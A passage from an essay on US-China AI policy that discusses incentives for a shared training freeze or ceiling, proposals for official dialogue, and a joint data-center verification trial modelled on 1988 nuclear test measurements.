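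The distrust extends to people who build the models. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expected AI to match his work within a year. He felt he had to keep racing because other companies would continue without him. He wanted the best AI to be cheap and open to everyone, and wrote, "I don't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to do that."

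Their strongest point is that a freeze favors whoever is ahead. If mutual restraint is worth only 2 to China, China has a reason to comply only if p exceeds 2/3. China would also have to admit inspectors, and perhaps use chips with foreign monitoring functions, in return for American promises that a new president could revoke.

A ban on all further progress would preserve the American lead, but a common ceiling on training would let Chinese developers catch up. The ceiling would be fairer to China and for that reason harder to get accepted in Washington. Both sides could examine the sensors before installation and take on their duties in stages, so that neither gave up much before the other did. The claim that the dangers are an American invention is weaker now that China's safety framework of September 2026 describes them too.

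### What the two governments could try first

Advice on the official AI dialogue ranges from cautious to ambitious. MacCarthy and Schonander want a modest exchange of technical practices and warn against anything like arms control. The Center for American Progress wants the two governments to discuss loss of control over AI and how to moderate the speed of development, although it did not expect a treaty from their September talks. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue to prepare verification measures, which would keep a later agreement possible without committing either government to it.

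Staffing problems could delay even the modest version. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both countries the people who know how to test models often lack authority, while those with authority lack technical staff.

A joint trial would bring the two groups together. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured the size of nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, and the results helped the two governments complete a treaty on underground tests. The United States and China could run a similar trial at an old data center in each country. Host engineers would run a mixture of declared and secret jobs on outdated chips, and the visitors would try to find the secret ones with power meters and network taps. The trial would give both countries their first real estimate of p without exposing either side's current models.
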